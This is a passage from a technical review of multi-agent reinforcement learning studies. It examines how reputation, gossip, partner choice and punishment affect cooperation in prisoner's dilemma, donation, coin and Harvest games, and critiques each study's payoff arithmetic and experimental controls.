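It multiplies only when the user sets the weight below 1. Under the default setting, having a reputation of 0.75 instead of 0.1 is worth 2.6 per round, while defecting against four neighbours in the harder dilemma gains 1.2, whatever the neighbours do. Cooperation would then always be the better choice.

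If the released code produced the runs at β = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, those runs must have used multiplication. It is less clear whether the main comparison did. Ren and colleagues write that LR2 agents maintained cooperation even at T = 2. At β = 0.5, a defector with the worst possible reputation would earn 0.5 × 2 = 1 from a cooperator, and a cooperator with the best possible reputation would also earn 1. So at T = 2, multiplication with β at 0.5 or above cannot make cooperation strictly better, at least within a round. Either those runs used a lower β or the additive bonus, or the agents' responses to one another sustained the cooperation.

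### Reward without observation

LR2's agents can have reputation in their observations, in both their observations and their reward, or in neither. Ren and colleagues do not report results for agents with reputation only in the reward. Testing such agents in the harder dilemma would show whether observing reputations contributes anything to the 0.98. If they also reached 0.98, agents would not need to see reputations. If they stayed near the 0.10 and 0.28 of the stag hunts without reputation, both placements would be necessary, one to make cooperation stable and the other to reach it.

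Du and colleagues' agents have reputation in the reward and not in the state, but they can't substitute for an LR2 variant with that design, because their game, learning algorithm and reward formula all differ from LR2's. A simpler substitute would be to train agents without reputation directly on the payoffs 0.875, 0.715, 0 and −0.26. This would separate the effect of changing the game from everything else that reputation does in LR2.

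*Gossip Agents*, a newer study by Wu and Silva (2026), lacks that condition. They randomly divided 15 agents into groups of five every round, so lasting clusters couldn't form. Agents played a prisoner's dilemma against everyone in their group, and defecting always earned exactly 1 more per round than cooperating. Each agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of the others, and its reward was the game payoff plus its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1.

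With reputation, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds. They consistently defected in a version that removed both the reputation observations and the bonus. An agent that always cooperates approaches a reputation of 1, and one that keeps exploiting cooperators approaches −1. This difference of 2 is more than the 1 gained by defecting, so among cooperators the bonus is enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection, even for agents that can't see reputations.

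Wu and Silva also varied how far agents' opinions of one another spread, from nearby agents to the whole population, and found little effect on cooperation in this game. They suggest that agents learn little from gossip because they meet so many others directly. Another possible explanation is that the bonus depends on the population's average opinion of an agent, which may not change much when opinions spread more widely.

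## Partner choice, observed reputation and punishment in one simulation

The LR2 agents couldn't choose their partners. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) built a simulation that lets an experimenter add or remove partner choice, observed reputation and punishment separately. An agent's own reputation never enters its reward, but agents can gain or lose reward by punishing others.

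### Ten rounds with each partner

At the start of an episode, each of five agents either chooses a partner or gets one at random, and keeps it for ten rounds. An agent can't refuse another agent that has chosen it, so it may play with several partners in the same round. After every game, agents decide whether to punish anyone. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each combination of mechanisms 20 times for 2,000 episodes. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), the paper's first version, lists the payoffs, which are the same as in the 2019 partner-choice study.

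Each agent has separate neural networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing. The choosing network receives everyone's reputation. The punishing network normally receives only the two actions in the game it evaluates. The playing network receives both players' last actions and, in some conditions, both their reputations. Because its input includes the agent's own last action, it can connect a partner's retaliation with the agent's earlier defection, which the playing network in the 2019 study couldn't do.

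Reputation is a public running total that never resets. An agent gains 1 point for cooperating and loses 1 for defecting, whoever its partner is, so without punishment the rule would be image scoring. An agent also gains 2 points for punishing a defector and loses 3 for punishing a cooperator. Ana can therefore escape her dilemma by refusing Ben and then punishing him, which gains her 1 point overall. But a defector who punishes another defector also gains 1 point overall, the same as a cooperator who punishes nobody.

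### The price of punishing

In direct punishment, the two players in a game decide whether to punish each other. In third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each decide whether to punish one of the players. Either way, the punisher loses 10 and the target loses 3. The punisher gets some reward back only if the target defected, in which case the punishment counts as just. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried a costly scheme, which returns 7 and leaves the punisher 3 worse off, and a profitable scheme, which returns 12 and leaves the punisher 2 better off.

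If both players always punish defectors directly, the game changes as follows:

| One player's total | No punishment | Profitable scheme | Costly scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone defector | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | −5 |

With punishment, cooperating is better than defecting by 2, whatever the partner does. Under the profitable scheme, a selfish agent also wants to punish defectors, so the dilemma disappears even without reputation or partner choice. Under the costly scheme, everyone gains when defectors are punished, but an agent saves 3 by leaving the punishing to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

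Reputation might solve this problem if agents preferred partners who had punished defectors. Each selection brings ten games, worth 30 points in total with a cooperative partner, so one extra selection could make up for the 3 points an agent loses by punishing. But when punishers lost points, no population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, with or without partner choice.

The punishing network had little chance of discovering such a benefit. It doesn't observe the agent's own reputation, and its next observation hardly depends on whether it has just punished somebody. Like a one-step learner that can't observe its own label, it therefore learns only from the immediate loss of 3. Adding reputation to its input could let it connect punishing with the later benefit. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested that input, but evidently under the profitable scheme, where agents already had an immediate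 reason to punish.

### Cooperation when punishment pays

Under the profitable scheme, all the populations learned to cooperate:

| Punishment | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Effect of partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest, with about 10% of agents still defecting | Highest | Slightly more cooperation, with fewer fluctuations |
| Third-party | Higher | Intermediate | Slightly slower rise in cooperation |
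| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Slightly slower rise in cooperation |

Partner choice makes only a small difference here, as expected from the payoffs. If defectors stand to lose 3 to gain 1, the threat of losing partners adds little deterrence.

Agents learned to choose cooperators in nearly every case. But when 90% of agents cooperate, choosing at random finds a cooperator 90% of the time, so the final rate of choosing cooperators is a poor measure of how well agents choose. Agents showed no general preference for punishers. With direct punishment, however, they came to favour those who punished defectors, which may have helped partner choice raise cooperation in that condition.

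Exploration helps explain why cooperation takes time to appear and why it appears soonest with both kinds of punishment. The punishing network at first picks a random action 89% of the time. Suppose it otherwise punishes only defectors. At an exploration rate of ε, defecting then raises the chance of punishment by 1 − ε, so defection stops paying when

3(1 − ε) > 1

or when ε falls below 2/3. With two chances to punish each player, the expected loss doubles and the threshold rises to 5/6. Populations with only direct punishment went through a long period in which agents often punished cooperators, and cooperation didn't take off until about episode 350.

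Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that direct punishment leaves some defectors because agents punish less as cooperation spreads, which weakens the pressure to cooperate. But agents would punish less as defectors became rarer even if they still punished every defection. The incentive to cooperate depends on the share of defections that agents punish, which the paper doesn't report.

The difference in total reward comes largely from punishing cooperators. Each such punishment removes 13 points, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. A game of mutual cooperation yields only 4 points more than one of mutual defection, so punishing a cooperator once cancels the gain from more than three games. Populations with third-party punishment kept punishing some cooperators, while those with only direct punishment reportedly stopped.

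That contrast is hard to explain. The punishing network explores at least 20% of the time in every condition, so agents should punish at least a tenth of cooperators by chance. With 90% cooperation, about half of all punishments would then be unjust. If the published curves leave out exploration, they should leave it out for third-party punishment too. Until somebody explains the difference, the higher total reward with direct punishment is weaker evidence than it looks.

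The total also includes the reward for punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to a judicial system that lets people take an offender's property, but the offender loses only 3 and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from somewhere else. If an institution provided the 12, the welfare measure used by Han, Duong and Perc would subtract it, and a just punishment would reduce welfare by 13 instead of 1. This would probably not change which kind of punishment ends up with the highest welfare, because direct punishment leads to the fewest punishments. But it would make measured welfare much lower in the earlier period, when most agents defect and punish one another.

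### Where agents should see reputations

For populations with partner choice, Dasgupta and Musolesi varied whether the playing and punishing networks could see reputations. The choosing network always saw them:

| Networks that also see reputations | Third-party punishment | Direct punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Highest cooperation early, but not at the end | Highest cooperation |
| Playing only | Highest cooperation at the end | Some cooperation |
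| Punishing only | Defection | Defection |
| Both | Defection | Lowest cooperation of the four |

So the same information can help or harm agents in this simulation, depending on which decision they use it for. With third-party punishment, agents that saw reputations while playing learned more slowly but overtook the others after about 750 episodes.

Dasgupta and Musolesi think that reputations help cooperators avoid exploitation. Yet refusing to cooperate with a bad partner counts as defection, so an outsider can gain by punishing it. If outsiders punish reliably, an agent that refuses gains 1 and loses 3, so a selfish agent should cooperate with bad partners too. Reputations could therefore protect cooperators this way only when punishment is unreliable. In these runs, the playing network also receives the agent's own reputation, which may help it learn that good conduct attracts partners.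 Giving the network only the partner's reputation or only the agent's own would separate these explanations.

The harm in the punishing network is easier to understand. Under the profitable scheme, everything it needs to know is whether the target has just defected. If it can't tell defectors from cooperators, punishing pays only when

2q − 10(1 − q) > 0

where q is the share of defectors, so q must be above 5/6. A network that extra information confuses will therefore learn to stop punishing once a sixth of the population cooperates. Defection then becomes profitable again.

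Keeping reputation as a running total may cause some of the confusion. An agent plays about 20 games per episode, so one that always cooperates has about 10,000 points after 500 episodes. The network that receives this total also receives the agent's last action, coded as 0 or 1. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the totals. If the program feeds them in unscaled, they could outweigh the actions, and the results would reflect poor input scaling as much as the value of reputation. A score that covers only recent behaviour would keep reputation and actions on similar scales.

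Cooperation also depended on which actions counted towards an agent's score. Under either kind of punishment, agents cooperated most when the score was based on both playing and punishing, though for third-party punishment a score based on playing alone did almost as well. Scores based on punishing alone produced the most cooperation for the first 500 episodes but much less afterwards. This makes sense because once most agents cooperate, there are few defectors to punish, so cooperators can hardly add to their scores.

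Dasgupta and Musolesi also removed partner choice and punishment, leaving agents with random partners whose reputations and past actions they could see. Every agent ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi take this result, along with the ten Q-learners that defected under stern judging, as evidence that reputation is weak without other mechanisms.

But this test was harder than those in which observed reputation succeeded. With b = 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, helping a good partner is worthwhile if more than 37% of the others are discriminators (1/(0.9 × 3)), compared with 20.2% in the calculations for b = 5. Without punishment, the score is also plain image scoring, under which cooperation among Chiva Gil's learners collapsed too. The result therefore doesn't contradict those learners' success under stern judging.

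### Why partner choice failed under the costly scheme

No population learned to punish under the costly scheme, so the agents with partner choice were in much the same position as those of Anastassacos and colleagues in 2019, who could also choose partners by reputation and didn't deliberately punish defectors. Yet only the 2019 agents learned to cooperate. Partner choice and reputation may be unable to solve the second-order free-rider problem, as Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude, but the 2019 agents cooperated without having to solve it.

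The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 2019 study | Dasgupta and Musolesi, costly scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Games before choosing again | 1 | 10 |
| Record used to choose partners | Last action | Lifetime score |
| Training | Mostly cooperative after about 15,000 episodes | 2,000 episodes in total |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Option to punish | No | Yes, at a loss |

Short training alone could explain the failure. In the 2019 study, mutual defection kept rising until about episode 2,500, so stopping those runs at 2,000 would also have shown defection. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that their populations had converged by episode 2,000, and their agents learn to choose cooperators within that time when punishment is rewarding. But a population can stay in defection for a long time before its members learn to choose partners well enough to leave it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents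 also choose a partner only once per episode, so the partner-choice network has only 2,000 decisions to learn from.

Keeping a partner for ten rounds delays the reward for good conduct. Take the earlier simplified model, in which an agent in good standing plays two games a round and one in bad standing plays one. Suppose an agent defects for a whole episode against partners that always cooperate. It gains 1 in each of its two games, and ten rounds later it starts missing a game worth 3 in every round. Cooperation pays if

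2 < 3γ¹⁰

which requires γ above 0.96. At 0.99 the right-hand side is 2.71, but at 0.9 it is only 1.05. Partner choice alone therefore gives these agents too little reason to cooperate, though the same agents would have had enough at the 2019 discount factor. Retaliation within the ten rounds could still make defection unprofitable, if the partner has learned to retaliate.

Even this calculation may overstate the penalty for defecting, because it assumes that an agent loses its good standing after one bad episode, which may not happen with a lifetime score. An agent with 10,000 points loses about 40 by defecting for an episode instead of cooperating, and it keeps its place if its nearest rival is further behind than that. Dasgupta and Musolesi adopted the longer record because an agent can fake a good last action. A lifetime total is harder to fake, but it lets agents keep benefiting from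 an old reputation and makes early mistakes slow to repair.

The option to punish can also discourage cooperation, even if agents learn not to use it. At an exploration rate of 20%, an agent with direct punishment punishes a cooperative partner by chance in 10% of games. It loses an average of 1 point per game this way and another 0.3 from its partner's exploration, so an extra game between cooperators is worth 1.7 points instead of 3. Defecting in two games gains 2 points, so in the simplified model the threat of missing one game no longer deters defection at any discount factor. Early in training, when the exploration rate is 89%, an agent loses almost 3 points overall from an extra game with a cooperator.

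Population size is a less likely explanation. Dasgupta and Musolesi also tried populations of up to 30 and found similar results, but only for partner choice combined with punishment that cooperation could depend on. Leung and colleagues' 30 agents chose a new partner every round and couldn't punish, but cooperation began to dominate among them after about 12,500 episodes. It also survived in populations of 50, which counts against Dasgupta and Musolesi's premise that reputation and partner choice have a negligible effect in larger groups.

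The run that would settle most of this is partner choice with no punishment stage:

| | Random partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Defection | Not reported |
| Costly punishment | Defection | Defection |
| Profitable punishment | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The simulation can already run the missing case because each stage can be removed. Running it for at least 15,000 episodes, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, would show whether the failure came from punishment, impatience or stopping too early.

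### Mechanisms that change together

Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each kind of punishment the inputs that had worked best for it, so that no condition would be at a disadvantage. Agents therefore see reputations while playing in populations with third-party punishment, alone or combined with direct punishment, but not in those with only direct punishment. This is a reasonable way to compare each design at its best, but the direct and third-party conditions then also differ in what agents observe. The inputs were also chosen based on results from populations with partner choice, then used in populations without it.

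The choice of inputs also affects the tests of partner choice. With direct punishment and random partners, no network uses reputations. Adding partner choice introduces reputations too, so the small rise in cooperation cannot be attributed to partner choice alone. With third-party punishment, agents see reputations whether or not they choose their partners, so only the matching changes. In that comparison, partner choice slightly delayed cooperation.

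Direct reciprocity is possible in every condition. Partners stay together for ten rounds and remember each other's last actions, so an agent can respond to a defection in the next round without consulting anyone's reputation. At γ = 0.9, losing a partner's cooperation for one round lowers an agent's return by 2.7, more than the 1 it gains by defecting. In the populations without partner choice or punishment, this incentive wasn't enough for agents to learn cooperation from scratch. It may still help sustain cooperation that punishment has started. Reassigning partners at random every round, under the same punishment rules, would show how much it helps.

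## Published methods run side by side

Researchers usually test a new training method by comparing it with other people's methods in the same game. Song and colleagues did this with COOPER (short for "cooperation with emergent reputation"), whose agents learn both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. The agents learn only from their game payoffs and meet partners at random, so COOPER is an observed reputation design. One of the methods they compared it with was LR2, which puts reputation in the reward.

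### How COOPER works

Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and all ratings start at 0. The agents also belong to a social network, in which each can see its neighbours' ratings. Every round has three steps:

1. A gossip module combines the agent's ratings with those of its neighbours.
2. A playing module chooses an action, using the agent's rating of its partner and the neighbours' ratings of the agent itself.
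3. A rating module updates the agent's rating of its partner, using what both did in their last two games together.

During training, a COOPER agent's playing module receives the rating from after the game instead of the one it used when it acted. This lets the payoffs train the rating and gossip modules too. But the later rating already reflects the action, so the update doesn't evaluate the decision the agent faced. Ordinary PPO uses the same input for acting and learning. Because COOPER doesn't, there is less reason to expect its agents to settle on whatever earns them the most.

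Song and colleagues ran ten agents in episodes of 50 steps and averaged the results over six runs. In their donation game, an agent that helps usually loses 0.3 and its partner gains 0.5. In their coin game, two agents earn 1 for each coin they pick up on a small grid, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Each pair meets between five and six times per episode, and the rating module stores their past games, so direct reciprocity is possible throughout.

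These are the methods as Song and colleagues implemented them:

| Method | Reward | Source of the ratings | Tested in a population of learners only |
|---|---|---|---|
| COOPER | Game payoff | Learned by each agent | Yes |
| Plain PPO | Game payoff | Not specified | Yes |
| LR2 | Game payoff multiplied by a factor that rises with the agent's own rating | Average of neighbours' ratings | Yes |
| Smit and Santos's method | Game payoff | Stern judging | No |
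| Anastassacos and colleagues' method | Average of game payoff and payoff against a copy | Set with the help of fixed agents | No |

### One learner among nine fixed agents

In one set of tests, a single learner joined nine agents with fixed rules. The fixed agents raised a partner's rating by 0.25 when it cooperated, lowered it by 0.25 when it defected, and passed these changes on to their neighbours. Some played tit-for-tat but defected against any partner whose rating was below 0.25. Others defected unless they rated their partner above 0.5.

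COOPER did better than the other methods among tit-for-tat players, among defectors and in a mixed population that also included unconditional cooperators. It cooperated enough with the defectors to make them cooperate in return, and its good ratings of them then spread by gossip until they cooperated with one another. In the mixed population, it gave the three types different ratings and cooperated slightly less with the unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate.

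Tit-for-tat players reward cooperation directly, so a learner can do well against them without reputation. The defectors are a better test of reputation. Without gossip, the learner would have to help each defector three times to get its rating above 0.5, losing 0.9 in total. It would then have fewer than three games left with that defector, each worth 0.2, so it couldn't recover the loss. Gossip makes the ratings rise about twice as fast. The learner's average rating then passes 0.5 after about ten rounds, in which it loses 3, and it gains about 8 over the remaining 40 rounds.

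However, a selfish agent would not keep cooperating after that. These defectors look only at the rating, so an agent that alternately helps and refuses each of them can keep its rating between 0.75 and 1. This would earn an average of 0.35 per game, compared with 0.2 for constant cooperation. COOPER's high cooperation rate therefore shows that it found a profitable response to reputations, but not the most profitable one.

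### Ten COOPER agents learning together

When all ten agents were COOPER learners, they cooperated 72.6% of the time in the donation game on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. They cooperated less on a small-world network, where most links are local, and least when everyone was linked to everyone else. In the coin game, COOPER improved results only moderately.

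The result depended on the set-up. With the same amount of training, cooperation on scale-free networks fell to 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60. With ten agents, cooperation was 38% if all ratings started at 1, 56% if they started at −1 and 48% if they started at random. Allowing agents to misreport their ratings reduced cooperation to 47%. Removing the gossip module lowered cooperation, and removing the rating module eliminated it.

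Observed reputation could in principle sustain cooperation here. Under the condition Geng and colleagues derived, with COOPER's discount factor of 0.99, partners would have to see an agent's reputation in at least 61% of encounters if the cost is 0.3, and at least 20% if it is 0.1. They would also have to treat agents with good reputations better, which COOPER's agents don't seem to do.

Song and colleagues report that agents on a fully connected network learned to cooperate with partners they rated above −0.3 and defect against those they rated below −0.6. In their two-player example, however, a player's rating of its partner falls by about 1 when the player itself cooperates and rises by about 1 when it defects, whatever the partner did. Both players therefore cooperate in one round and defect in the next. They earn an average of 0.1 a round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

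Song and colleagues call this alternating strategy a Nash equilibrium, but it is not one, at least under the rules they state. Their reason is that a player gains nothing by defecting once: it earns 0.5 instead of 0.2, then loses 0.3 in the next round when it cooperates and its partner defects. A player that always defects avoids that loss. It receives 0.5 every other round and nothing in the others, for an average of 0.25 a round.

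Agents with few links on the scale-free network are even easier to exploit. They always cooperate unless both players cooperated in their last game, in which case they cooperate only some of the time. A constant defector earns 0.5 in every game against such an agent. So the 72.6% doesn't show that agents cooperate to protect their reputations. The mismatch in training may be why the learners don't discover that defecting earns more. Adding one constant defector to a trained population would show whether the others ever stop helping it.

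### Does LR2 penalize a good reputation?

In their main comparison with LR2, Song and colleagues used a fully connected network and lowered the cost of helping to 0.1 because LR2 performs poorly in harder dilemmas. COOPER agents cooperated the most, and plain PPO agents ended up defecting. COOPER also performed best on all three kinds of network at a cost of 0.3.

Song and colleagues blame LR2's multiplier for magnifying the loss of a reputable agent that helps a defector, the objection mentioned earlier. These are the rewards at a cost of 0.1, with LR2's β set to 0.5 as in their experiments:

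| Agent's own rating | Multiplier | Helps a defector | Both cooperate | Exploits a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An LR2 agent's loss from helping a defector grows with its reputation, but this can't explain why COOPER does better, because the loss never exceeds the 0.1 that a COOPER agent loses at any rating. At the start, when every rating is 0, the LR2 agent loses only half that. The multiplier that increases the loss also makes mutual cooperation more rewarding for agents with good reputations, which the criticism mentions only in passing.

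As in LR2's original games, the formula can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose cooperators have a rating of 1, defectors have a rating of −1, and a share x of partners cooperate. Cooperating then earns 0.5x − 0.1 and defecting earns 0, so cooperating earns more than defecting when more than 20% of partners cooperate.

Song and colleagues also changed LR2 by using ratings from −1 to 1. In the original, *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ratings run from 0 to 1, so at β = 0.5 even the worst defector keeps half its payoff:

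| Cost of helping | Share of cooperating partners needed, ratings from −1 to 1 | Share needed, ratings from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 60% | Cooperation never pays |

The wider scale should therefore have helped LR2, but an agent rated −1 gets a reward of zero whatever it does, so it can learn only from what happens in later rounds. The formula also works only if ratings reflect the rated agent's conduct. If the LR2 agents learned to rate the way COOPER's did, the multiplier would have given them no reason to cooperate.

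LR2 reached 99% cooperation in its original tests, which makes its poor showing here more surprising. Those tests used randomly matched pairs and games slightly harder than Song and colleagues' game with a cost of 0.1. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, Song and colleagues' game has T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, while the original games had T between 1.30 and 1.37 and S = −0.33. The difference between the two sets of results more likely comes from the new implementation than from putting reputation in the reward. At a cost of 0.3, the rescaled values are T = 2.5 and S = −1.5, well outside the range originally tested.

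### What the other baselines leave open

PPO's failure is hard to interpret because it isn't clear whether its agents had any reputations to observe. Song and colleagues gave PPO the same inputs as COOPER, including ratings, but didn't specify who rates the agents when all of them use PPO. If nobody does, the ratings stay at 0 and PPO is a control without reputation, but if some rule assigns ratings, PPO is a design that let agents observe reputations and still failed.

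Song and colleagues left Smit and Santos's method out of the tests with learners only, because it needs a predefined norm. That removed the comparison most relevant to where reputation is placed, since stern judging has worked well for learners that only observe reputations. They also describe stern judging as giving a bad reputation only to agents that cooperate with someone whose standing differs from their own. The standard norm also gives one to agents that refuse to cooperate with a good partner. If the program follows their description, defectors never lose their good reputations, and the method has little chance of producing cooperation.

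Besides their rewards, COOPER and LR2 differ in their networks, their rating rules and how they train the playing module. Training COOPER agents with LR2's multiplier applied to their reward, and nothing else changed, would isolate the effect of putting reputation in the reward.

Lin and colleagues also used LR2 as a baseline when they tested their reciprocity gradient against fixed opponents. They compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range, which learned from the game payoffs alone. Both learned to give almost nothing, whatever the recipient's reputation. Putting reputation in the reward therefore made no visible difference, though the two methods also used different algorithms.

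The criticism of LR2 applies more strongly in that game because only one player gives at a time. A donor loses in any round in which it gives, and gains only in rounds when it is the recipient. Multiplying by reputation makes the loss larger for a donor in good standing. But TD3 has no multiplier and failed in the same way, so the multiplier can't fully explain the failure.

### Switching two mechanisms on and off

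An older study, *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained the same agents with and without observed reputation, and with and without the introspective reward of Anastassacos and colleagues.

In their game, two players have four coins each and decide whether to contribute them. The program multiplies the contributions by a number f and divides the result equally. A player that contributes gets 2f coins back and gives its partner 2f. At f = 1.5, this is a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1. Above f = 2, a player gets back more than it contributed, and below f = 1, two players who both contribute end up with less than if both had kept their coins.

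When reputation is enabled, an agent sees its partner's label but not its own. An observer applies stern judging if f is at least 1 and otherwise leaves the labels unchanged. Two agents from a pool of ten play 200 rounds together before the program draws a new pair and a new f. After the first round, each label therefore describes how its owner has just treated the same partner. The experiment is mostly about direct reciprocity, even though reputations convey the agents' past conduct.

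When agents knew f exactly, Q-learners at f = 1.5 defected without reputation or the introspective reward, and cooperated with reputation alone. With the introspective reward alone, they cooperated 51% of the time. Agents that used neural networks instead of tables cooperated 78% of the time without either mechanism. Reputation raised this further, while the introspective reward made no significant difference. Orzan and colleagues suggest that these agents carried over behavior they learned in games with a higher f, which made up half of their training range.

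The 51% is surprising because the introspective reward put 90% of its weight on the imagined game, so always contributing should beat always keeping the coins by 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 a round. But the program draws the imagined action separately from the agent's policy, so the imagined payoff doesn't depend on the agent's real action in that round. Within a round, keeping the coins is still better by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The agents may have hovered between the two actions because contributing earned more as an overall policy, even though keeping the coins earned more in any single decision.

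### When agents are unsure which game they are playing

Orzan and colleagues then added random noise to each agent's view of f, with a standard deviation of 2. This is a lot of noise for a number that ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. The table gives the average cooperation of the neural-network agents over 20 runs. Its last column is a calculation of how often a selfish agent without reputation information should contribute:

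| True f | Neither mechanism | Reputation observed | Introspective reward | Both | Selfish optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The last column follows from the fact that contributing is profitable if f is above 2, the middle of the training range. A selfish agent should therefore contribute whenever the noisy value it sees is above 2. At a true f of 1.5, this happens 40% of the time.

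Agents with neither mechanism contribute much less than is in their own interest, even at f = 3.5, where contributing is best whatever the partner does. The introspective reward brings them within eight percentage points of the selfish optimum in every game. Most of its apparent benefit in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore come from helping agents learn under noise, because even a selfish agent would often contribute there by mistake.

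At f = 1.5, observing reputations adds 17 percentage points without the introspective reward but only 4 with it. Orzan and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms have similar effects when used separately. Reputation may also help agents guess which game they are in. The observer uses the true f to decide whether to update the labels, so a partner's label can reveal something about f as well as about the partner.

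Fixed discriminators, which Orzan and colleagues call steering agents, raised cooperation further. With reputation alone, cooperation at f = 1.5 was 33% without steering agents, 64% when they made up half the pool and 98% when they made up nine-tenths. But they also raised cooperation at f = 0.5, where contributing hurts the group, from 22% to 45%. Adding the introspective reward reduced that 45% to 13%, but also lowered cooperation at f = 1.5 from 98% to 81%.

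The figures for nine-tenths are hard to reconcile with the stated rules. Steering agents observe f with the same noise and contribute only if the observed value is at least 1. When the true f is 1, they should therefore contribute half the time, yet the reported cooperation in that game is also 98%. Either the average leaves out the steering agents or they didn't follow the rule as described.

The four combinations don't correspond to the placements of reputation either. The introspective reward contains no reputation when labels are off, but when labels are on, it favours discriminators with a good label. The runs with both mechanisms therefore put reputation in the observations and, indirectly, in the reward. As with LR2, no run puts reputation in the reward alone.

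### Changing what agents know while rewarding reputation

Wu and Silva varied the information more directly in Harvest, where ten agents collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and stop growing back where agents have picked them all. Agents can also use a beam to remove one another from play temporarily. Each agent sees the others in one of two colours, depending on whether its opinion of them is negative. As in the prisoner's dilemma that Wu and Silva tested, each agent's reward at every step includes its own reputation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

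All the agents with reputations received this bonus, but they learned different amounts from gossip:

| Version | Apples per agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | About 50 | Least peaceful, least accurate punishment |
| Own observations only | Above 110 | Apples lasted longer, but results varied widely between runs |
| Gossip with nearby agents | Higher | More sustainable and more consistent |
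| Gossip with everyone | Highest | Most accurate punishment, lower equality |

Agents more than doubled their harvest without any gossip, so sharing opinions contributed much less than the rest of the reputation system. The reputation bonus is large enough to explain the increase. An episode has 1,000 steps, so an agent with a perfect reputation would earn 1,000 from the bonus, compared with little more than 110 from apples. Even an average reputation of 0.2 would be worth more than the whole harvest.

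When everyone shared opinions through gossip, agents aimed their beams more reliably at those with bad reputations. The inequality may have increased because an agent with a bad reputation then could not escape it and had little chance to recover. Gossip also affects later opinions, and therefore the bonus, so the versions differ slightly in their rewards too. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no version had only the bonus or only the observations.
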